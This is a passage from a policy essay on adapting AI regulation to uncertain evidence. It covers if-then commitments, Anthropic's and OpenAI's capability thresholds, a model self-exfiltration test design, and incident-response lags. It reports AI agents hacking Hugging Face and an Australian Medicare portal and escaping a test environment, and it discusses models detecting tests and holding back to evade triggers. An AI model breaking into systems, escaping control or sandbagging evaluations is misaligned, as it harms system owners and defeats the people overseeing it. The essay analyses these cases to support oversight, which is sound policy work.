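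The two sides have since moved closer. In *Science* in July 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had used uncertainty to prevent action, and argued that policy should help produce evidence faster. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protect independent researchers who try to get past a model's safeguards. This time the article listed several authors' links with industry.

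California's expert report on frontier AI, which Newsom commissioned after his veto and which was published in June 2025, went further on the standard of proof. It argued that governments need not wait for a harm to happen, since nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode in a city to know what it would do. Nuclear weapons are an easy case, however, because physicists can calculate the effects of an explosion and no one can do the same for a model that escapes control. The report recommended greater transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which contains versions of all three. The report's three leaders also co-wrote the *Science* article, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks.

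Narayanan, who also signed the *Science* article, and Kapoor reject drastic measures for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a policy designed for one view of AI may make things worse if another view is right. For example, limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies might keep it away from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' defences. They prefer resilience measures, such as better cyber defences and screening of synthetic DNA orders. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI.

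Resilience is worth having in nearly every future, including those in which a dangerous model comes from a country that ignores American law. But it helps only if a society survives to recover, so anyone who thinks AI might cause extinction within a few years will regard this programme as useful but far from enough. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such forecasts.

### Late warnings and false alarms

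The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) is the best-known attempt to find out whether governments usually act too late or too early. It examines 14 hazards, including asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. The agency cites an estimate that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion. In 1965 the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, was plausible but unproven.

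A second volume followed in 2013 with 20 new case studies. For one chapter, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for the opposite mistake, in which governments acted against a danger that did not exist. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and concluded that only four fit that description. In one of these, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a rare form of paralysis in a few hundred of them. In most of the other 84, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, or governments had not acted on the alarm.

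The agency chose its main cases because the harm had proved real, so they show how harmful delay can be (H) but not how often a new warning is correct (p). The 88 cases can't be used to estimate p either, because they come from public arguments about false alarms and not from a complete list of warnings. Neither set therefore shows that 95% of early warnings are right. Estimating p would require listing the warnings that scientists gave in, say, 1960, before anyone knew the outcome, and following all of them.

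False alarms are also harder to discover than real warnings that governments ignored. Asbestos left thousands of identifiable victims. If a government bans a harmless chemical, companies stop selling it and researchers have little reason to keep studying it, so the case may never be settled. Nobody can count the people who would have benefited from a product that a company never developed. The 34 case studies are good evidence that governments sometimes ignore strong warnings for decades, but much weaker evidence that a government should act on a particular warning about AI.

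### What is worth doing on either view

People who disagree about p, the probability of danger, can still agree to find out more. In the basic case above, a government choosing between acting and waiting has an expected loss equal to the smaller of 60p and 10 × (1 − p). A testing programme that showed immediately whether the danger was real would remove that loss. If the programme cost 1, anyone who put p between about 2% and 90% would find it worth running. If it found the answer only half the time and otherwise revealed nothing, the range would still be about 3% to 80%.

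That is a good argument for public testing laboratories, requirements to report incidents and disclose test results, and legal protection for staff and outside researchers who reveal problems. These measures help whether the truth turns out to be alarming or reassuring, because governments need the information to decide which models to restrict if they act early, or when to act if they wait.

These measures also have costs. Casper and colleagues respond that documenting tests is much cheaper than obeying a ban, and that the leading companies have already promised to do much of it. That is true of those companies but may not be true of small ones. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million, the level at which SB 53's fuller duties begin, but 20% at a start-up earning $10 million. Companies may also object that published test results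 could show criminals what a model can do. A law can address this by requiring companies to give the government the full results and the public a redacted version.

Companies fear that what they disclose will be used against them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help an opponent in court. If documentation is voluntary, a company that keeps careful records of dangers puts itself at a disadvantage. A legal duty to document removes that disadvantage by applying to its competitors too. Such a duty may also lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

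A testing programme can also do harm if people trust it too much. Since models can detect when they are being tested, a government that treats a good result as proof of safety may be worse off than one that knows it is ignorant. The programme can also become an excuse for delay if every result leads to a request for another study. The calculation above assumes that the government will act on what it learns. If it has no legal power to stop a dangerous model, or needs two years to pass a law giving it that power, the test results will be worth much less than calculated.

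## How to write rules that change as evidence arrives

A government that needs a new law for every alarming test result will usually act late. It can avoid some of the delay by passing a law in advance that sets out what will happen if a particular result appears. Such a law specifies what to monitor, what result triggers a response, what the response is, who certifies that the trigger has been met, and under what condition the response will be lifted.

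Suppose a water company has to ban garden hoses when its reservoirs fall below 50% of capacity. A government inspector reads the gauges, and the ban ends when the reservoirs are back above 65%. The gap between the two figures keeps the ban from starting and stopping every time it rains. Legislators can easily forget the exit condition, but without one, a false alarm may do harm for years, and companies have good reason to fight the trigger from the start.

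Gauges measure water directly, whereas a test score is only indirect evidence of what an AI model can do. Xavier therefore wants public bodies to use patterns of incidents and signs of misuse as triggers too, and to review their rules every three or six months.

### Adaptive pathways and if-then commitments

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues named one version of this idea in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), a study of water management in the Rhine delta. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer be enough, which they call its tipping point. For example, a higher dyke might be enough until the sea has risen by 40 centimetres. They then map which measures could follow, so that no early step blocks a later one, and monitor the sea for signs that a tipping point is near. The plan sets the order of the measures, but their dates depend on how fast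 the sea rises. Britain's Environment Agency has such a plan for the Thames estuary. In 2023 it brought forward the raising of some of London's river defences from 2065 to 2050, without needing a new plan.

The trigger has to come before the tipping point by at least as long as the response takes. For AI, the trigger can be surprisingly low. Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place by the time models have a time horizon of a working month, or 167 hours, and companies need six months to build them. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will more than triple in those six months, so the trigger should be about 53 hours. If testing and certification take another two months, it should be about 36 hours. METR's measurement in November 2026 was already around a working week, or about 40 hours.

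The other version is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023 and explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator commits to a rule that "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and delays the model if they are not. In his main example, X is the ability to advise a would-be attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The attacker has no relevant expertise, but has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months. If a model has this ability, the developer may release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it.

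People who disagree about when, or whether, a capability will arrive can still accept such a commitment. Someone who expects it next year expects the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than the tests. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) similarly argues that preset thresholds let people decide who will act and how without having to predict when action will be needed. It recommends that governments verify and enforce the commitments companies have made.

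Karnofsky's trigger is hard to measure because the real experiment would involve making a weapon. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, which is slow and expensive, or give the model a biology exam, which is much easier than the real task. A model that fails the exam is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when tests show the capability is near.

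If-then commitments also don't suit every harm. Karnofsky thinks that risks which build up through many small incidents may be better handled by watching for them and reacting. A pathway may suit those risks better. For example, a labour ministry could plan a sequence of measures, from better data to wage subsidies, and introduce them in turn as the hiring of beginners falls.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds like Karnofsky's from risk thresholds, which limit the risk itself, and suggests using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. This is logical, since the same model is less dangerous behind good safeguards. But a risk threshold requires an estimate of the probability of harm, and the experts disagree about that probability.

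### Legal devices for changing a rule

A legislature that wants its rules to change can choose among several devices.

| Device | How the rule changes | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Officials report on the rule by a set date, and the legislature may amend it | Cheap, and elected representatives decide | They can ignore the report |
| Sunset date | The rule expires unless the legislature renews it | It forces a decision | A useful rule can die in a deadlock |
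| Delegated power | A minister or agency changes a number or a list | Fast | Weaker democratic control, and lawsuits |
| Technical standard | A committee of specialists rewrites the method for meeting a duty | Detailed and practical | Large companies can afford more seats |
| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator lets a few firms try a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed | Evidence before a general rule | Few firms, which gain a head start |

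Under a review clause, those who want to change a rule have to assemble a majority, whereas under a sunset date, those who want to keep it do. Neither guarantees that evidence will decide whether a rule survives or changes. Congress later made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act of 2001 that were due to expire. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed in October 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget, and Congress revived it six weeks later.

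Delegated powers work well for numbers that go out of date quickly, if the law specifies which ones an agency may change and within what limits. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, so a vague delegation makes lawsuits more likely. Standards committees have more technical knowledge than most ministries, but they work by consensus and can be slow. The European bodies writing standards for the EU's AI Act missed their first deadline, in April 2025.

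Sandboxes clearly benefit the firms inside them. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2020) that firms entering the British financial regulator's sandbox then raised about 15% more capital than comparable firms outside it. The study does not show whether the regulator wrote better rules as a result. If the regulator relaxes a rule that was protecting people, the firm's customers bear the risk.

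Every change also burdens those who had adapted to the old rule. A company with a compliance department can handle a new test every six months far more easily than a start-up can. If the rule never changes, the public bears the burden, because it either goes unprotected from new dangers or pays for precautions against old ones.

### The EU's threshold for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left out general-purpose models. Member states were already discussing whether to add them when OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap obvious. The law that the EU adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. Its developer must test it for dangers,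 reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

Training compute is useful as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and the result does not depend on how well a tester writes the prompts. But it misses some capable models. The number of operations is roughly 6 × the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text × the number of pieces in its training data. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its December 2024 model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each piece and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. With a little more training, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that it reported to be about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming.

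Part of R1's ability comes from working through long answers. The EU's threshold does not count the computing power a model uses at run time, so a developer can improve a model's results considerably without getting closer to the threshold. The threshold also covers models that are no longer advanced. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, then two years from now a model at today's frontier will have only a twentieth of the leading model's training compute.

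The Act has remedies for both problems. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold or add other indicators by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend to six. These powers make the rule much easier to correct than the 2021 proposal would have been, but someone still has to notice that a model like R1 deserves attention.

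The United States briefly had a similar rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Neither president needed Congress's approval.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy linked capability levels to sets of safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready. Later versions let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level without equivalent ones.

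Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry. The company still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case that its own models are safe and Anthropic cannot match them. It also promises to maintain its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

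Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Karnofsky, who had joined the company and led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, possibly for years, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the capability. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgments, but his role there means he is hardly neutral.

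The thresholds also turned out to be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and newer models had already surpassed the one tested. Anthropic had switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out the danger. It could afford them, so it did not need to wait for proof. Justifying a pause of several years on the same evidence, or persuading a government to impose one, would have been much harder.

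Changing the policy let down people who had relied on it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky replies to such critics that he never meant the policy to commit the company to pausing regardless of what others did, though he accepts that Anthropic let people believe it would. Williams and Freund were mostly critical at first, but came to think that an honest retreat was better than a promise the company would not have kept.

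The episode is good evidence that a company will not keep a trigger if the required response could make it lose its place in the market. It is much weaker evidence against putting the same trigger into law, because a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, though not its Chinese ones.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's framework includes a "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at this level can, given suitable tools, find unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, all without human direction. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*. OpenAI ran more tests, paused some training and on 1 September declared that Astra was its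 first Critical model.

OpenAI released the model two days later. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists the new precautions, including stricter isolation and encryption of the model's files. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools and warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that, for business customers using Astra through their own software, such a mistake stops the task, even if the work has nothing to do with security.

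OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold, since it could have kept quiet. But the meaning of "Critical" had changed. Under the framework that the Carnegie Endowment paper describes, OpenAI could not keep developing a model that was still Critical after safeguards, and could release a model only if safeguards brought its risk down to "medium". A 2025 revision replaced those limits with a requirement that safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. Astra might also have satisfied the old rule if its safeguards were good enough, but outsiders cannot easily tell. OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided both that Astra had reached it and that the safeguards were adequate.

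The threshold also did not cover the most serious incident of the summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tarre, OpenAI said that Astra was not involved. The models responsible were below the level at which the strictest precautions began.

### How to recognise a failing trigger

A trigger is too vague if two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the line. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has this problem. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In April the company had to explain that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI greatly sped up research but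 other sources of progress shrank, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up would not settle whether progress had doubled, because the true figure could plausibly have been anything from 1.3 to 3 times and the estimate used a different starting period.

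Vague thresholds can also weaken cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a shared disaster. When they did not know exactly how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate.

A rule can also be vague about the response it requires. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, Amazon's framework bars the public release of a model above a critical threshold without "appropriate" safeguards. An inspector would need a definition of "appropriate" to judge whether Amazon had complied.

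A trigger needs an outside check if the people who judge the result would also bear the burden of the response. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk. Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review only when a model is highly capable and the company has removed important information from the public version of its report. In April 2026 Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders, request reviews and approve the reviewers.

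The easiest way to detect whether a developer moves a trigger when a model gets close to it is to compare the dates of amendments with the dates of test results. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with the duty to make a detailed case for safety once a model crossed it. In 2024, Anthropic had extended the interval between tests from three months to six after finishing a round of tests three days late.

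The dates do not prove bad faith. Anthropic says the shorter interval led to rushed tests, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although it did not think the threshold required one. Some changes also made the policy stricter, for example by extending it to certain models that only employees use. The amendments would be stronger evidence of bad faith if those made just before a burdensome response was due mostly made that response less likely.

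A trigger can also pass unnoticed because models already score close to full marks on the test. The remedy is to have a harder test ready before that happens. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people may have got used to warning signs. It imagines triggers someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive people or only pretends to share their aims. It finds that models have met or nearly met them, and calls for a pause. This is a useful check on changing standards, but the paper's triggers were chosen after the results were known. Some real early triggers were also set at the wrong level. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company decided that the level it had chosen did not justify them, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more tests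 and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but no longer brings those safeguards into force automatically.

Making triggers more sensitive to fix these problems also causes more false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm accumulate.

### A trigger written in full

It still makes sense to write laws that take effect when a model can copy itself, even now that AI agents have broken out of a test environment.

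| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can copy itself out of a developer's network and keep the copy running elsewhere without human help. |
| Measure | A public testing institute builds 60 sealed replicas of company networks, keeps their designs secret and replaces 20 of them every six months. The model gets one attempt at each, with its safeguards off and the best available tools. It succeeds if its copy runs for 24 hours on a simulated outside server. |
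| Trigger | Six successes in 60 attempts, or one confirmed escape in real use. |
| Certifier | The institute's director, who may not own shares in an AI company. |
| Deadline | The developer submits the model before connecting it to the internet. The institute reports within 21 days. If it is late, the response applies until it reports, for up to 30 more days. |
| Response | The developer may not connect the model to the internet, release it or publish its weights. |
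| Exit | The developer builds a gateway that controls all the model's outside connections. If the model fails to get past it in 300 attempts at the institute, the developer may release the model behind that gateway, but may not publish the weights. The institute repeats the test every six months. |
| Changes | The regulator may lower the trigger at once. It may raise it only after 60 days' public notice, and not for a model the institute has already tested. The rule expires after three years unless the legislature renews it. |

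The measure is specific enough for two teams to get similar results. If attempts are independent, a model with a true escape rate of 20% on such networks has about a 1% chance of staying below six successes, and one with a true rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of setting off the trigger. The developer could ask for a second test on 60 new networks and apply the response only if the model reached six successes both times. That would cut the chance of a false alarm to 0.6% and raise the chance of missing the more dangerous model to 2.4%.

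The exit condition is weaker than it looks. A clean record in 300 attempts rules out an escape rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but even a rate just under 1% would be far too high for a model that runs millions of times. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 attempts. A legislator could ask for that many if the institute had the computers to run them, but the developer would have to wait longer.

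Although the developer does not score its own test, it chooses which version of the model to submit. The law would need penalties for submitting a weaker version, and the institute would need the right to inspect the version in use. It would be hard for the regulator to raise the trigger to let a particular model through, because it cannot do so for a model that has already been tested. The legislature could still repeal the rule, and should be able to. Saturation is a smaller problem, since the trigger is near the bottom of the scale and the institute keeps replacing the networks.

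The design is most vulnerable to a model that detects when it is being tested. If a model that can escape from 20% of the networks holds back in half of its attempts, it will succeed in about 10% of them, and its chance of avoiding the trigger rises from about 1% to 44%. For this reason, one confirmed escape in real use also sets off the trigger. But that works only after a model has got out and somebody has noticed, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face noticed at first.

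## How long institutions take to respond and how to shorten it

A slow response often begins inside a company, before any official knows there is something to decide, as when OpenAI failed to notice the Hugging Face attack. The response lag is the time between a problem appearing and an institution's response taking effect. It can have up to six steps, and a government can pay to shorten each one. In this table, the first three delays come from one incident in Australia and the last three from European Union law.

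| Step | A measured delay | A way to shorten it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Up to 54 days before OpenAI recorded that its agent had entered a Medicare portal | Monitor agents while they work | Staff, computing power and many false alarms |
| Disclose | 29 more days before OpenAI told the government | A legal deadline | Early reports that are incomplete or wrong |
| Decide | 5 days before officials took the portal offline | A rehearsed plan and a named person with authority | Shutdowns over harmless events |
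| Enact | 39 months from the proposal of the AI Act to its entry into force | Powers delegated in advance | Less debate and weaker democratic control |
| Take effect | 24 months more before the EU could fine developers of general-purpose models | A shorter transition | Firms must comply before technical standards exist |
| Enforce | 55 months from the first complaints about Facebook and Instagram under the EU's data protection law to a fine | More inspectors, and deadlines for their decisions | Money, and weaker cases that courts may overturn |

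### What happens during the delay

If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) over a lag of L months. Over a one-year lag, AI's time horizon would grow by a factor of 8 if it doubled every four months, and by a factor of 3.6 if it doubled every 196 days, METR's figure for the years since 2019. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect, and over that period the time horizon would grow by a factor of 23 at the faster rate or 7 at the slower one.

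The lags of the steps add up to L, so a month saved at any step prevents the same amount of growth. A government should start with the step it can shorten most easily, which may not be the longest. If the doubling time is four months, cutting four months from the lag halves the growth factor, whether the lag was one year or five.

The formula roughly indicates how out of date the evidence behind a rule will be when the rule takes effect. It does not measure danger, because harm does not rise in proportion to time horizon. A model that can do 40-hour tasks may be no more dangerous than one limited to 4-hour tasks, or it may have crossed a critical threshold, such as being able to break into a well-defended network.

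Many of AI's effects on society depend more on adoption than on capability, and adoption grows much more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months in Census Bureau surveys. At that percentage growth rate, the share would double in about 28 months, and after a one-year delay it would be only 1.35 times as large. The survey counts a firm whether one clerk uses AI or the whole staff does, so actual use may be growing faster. Even so, a labour ministry responding to a fall in junior hiring probably has more time than the capability charts suggest, while a cybersecurity agency has less because attacks by AI agents do not depend on wide adoption.

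### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching its agents' earlier work. On 10 September, 83 days after the incident, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days because Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access 18 June, the date in California at the time.

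The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. A weekend followed, and on 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline. Albanese's office heard about it on 19 September and the public on 24 September.

The government received the email 83 days after the break-in, and the portal was removed five days later. Even perfectly efficient officials could have cut only five days from the total of 88, and a faster parliament would have made no difference. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

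The damage was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the company had found no evidence that it reached patient records. However, OpenAI searched its old records only because of the Hugging Face attack in July. Without that attack, the Medicare incident might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

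### From the Hugging Face attack to a federal probe

The response to the Hugging Face attack began sooner because the victim noticed it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this | 10 |
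| 23 July | Two members of Congress introduce a bill | 12 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports | 46 |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens a probe | 62 |
| 30 September | An official confirms a probe by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 81 |

The last row is a poor measure of the FTC's speed. The official told Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, and Axios reported that the probe had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The earlier rows are more useful, because they show that OpenAI identified its own agents four days after one victim's announcement but took up to 54 days in the Medicare case, where the victim had noticed nothing. A government could therefore speed up detection by giving victims an easy way to ask developers whether their agents carried out an attack, and by requiring developers to answer promptly.

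The bill of 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, shows how haste can leave gaps in legislation. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not apply to the incident that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November, so its sponsors had time to fix this.

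### Deadlines for reporting incidents

A reporting deadline shortens the disclosure step. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of this duty legally uncertain. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadline in days instead.

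| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
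| AI Kill Switch Act | A bill in committee | 15 days |

If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare incident from 12 August, when OpenAI had recorded it, a 15-day deadline would have brought the email forward by two weeks, to 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline to 15 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August. A deadline that starts at discovery can even give a company a reason not to look for incidents, so a reporting law should be paired with a duty to monitor.

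SB 53 would probably not have applied anyway. Most of its categories of incident involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, and an agent that reads health statistics causes none of these. A report under SB 53 would also have gone to California's government rather than Australia's. Legislators could define incidents more broadly, for example as any case in which a model enters a system without permission. They could also require the developer to tell the system's owner, who is best placed to fix the vulnerability.

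A broad definition and a short deadline produce more reports for officials to read. If 20 developers each filed 50 reports a month and each report took an official half a day, the work would take 500 working days a month, or about 25 full-time staff. Kornbluh puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, the centre could afford 40 people, and most of them would be reading reports. A two-stage system would help. Developers would send a few lines within 72 hours to say what happened and who is affected, then a full account only for the serious cases.

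SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue might rather pay that than face bad publicity.

### Auditors

An independent auditor can find what a company has missed or would prefer not to report. An Illinois law, SB 315, will soon require frontier developers to hire one, and California will soon start approving organisations to verify AI risks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

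Audits shorten detection only if they are frequent. If a problem starts at a random time and the next audit finds it, the average wait is half the interval between audits. With yearly audits, that is six months, much longer than OpenAI's own review took to find the Medicare incident. An auditor inside the company who could read its logs every day might find such an incident within days, but would cost far more and could start to see the company's staff as colleagues.

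Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, some factories continued to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Others were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and whose work other inspectors checked. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that the randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and that the plants they audited then polluted less. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model is safe, so an AI auditor would have more room to favor a paying client. The draft bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers would have let companies pay their own evaluators, though the company has promised to rewrite parts of it.

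The White House chose a voluntary route. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors would start about three months after the signing, much sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act's measures could take effect.

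The accord is quick partly because it requires little of its signatories. Companies argue over every word when they have to draft legal duties, but the accord's signatories can interpret "external auditor" as they like and face no penalty for missing a deadline. The accord would be more useful if it required the auditors to publish their findings, because Congress could then see what a binding law needs to cover.

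### Rehearsed plans

A plan prepared in advance shortens the decision step. In Australia, officials spent part of the nine days after OpenAI's email working out whom to tell. Nobody had contacted the country's AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser sent a text message suggesting it, "as we will get asked when they were advised". A one-page list of contacts would have solved that problem with little effort. The agency also needed someone with authority to take the portal offline before testers confirmed the weakness. That would have saved a few days, but it would also have caused needless shutdowns whenever a tip-off proved false.

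American bank regulators show how fast a prepared institution can act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took control on a Friday, and insured customers could reach their money by Monday. The agency already had the legal power to do this and had handled hundreds of earlier failures. But being prepared for a bank failure did not ensure that regulators acted on early warnings. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had not responded forcefully enough to weaknesses they had seen much earlier.

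AI regulators have had few emergencies to practise on, so they have reason to rehearse simulated ones, including one in which an email goes unread. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of the US House have launched a caucus that plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction. The caucus could explain an incident to Congress quickly, but it has no power to stop a model.

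### Passing a law

Where officials lack the power to act, the lag grows from days to years. The EU's AI Act is the best-documented example.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes it |
| August 2024 | It enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines |
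| December 2027 | Duties begin for most high-risk systems, postponed from August 2026 |
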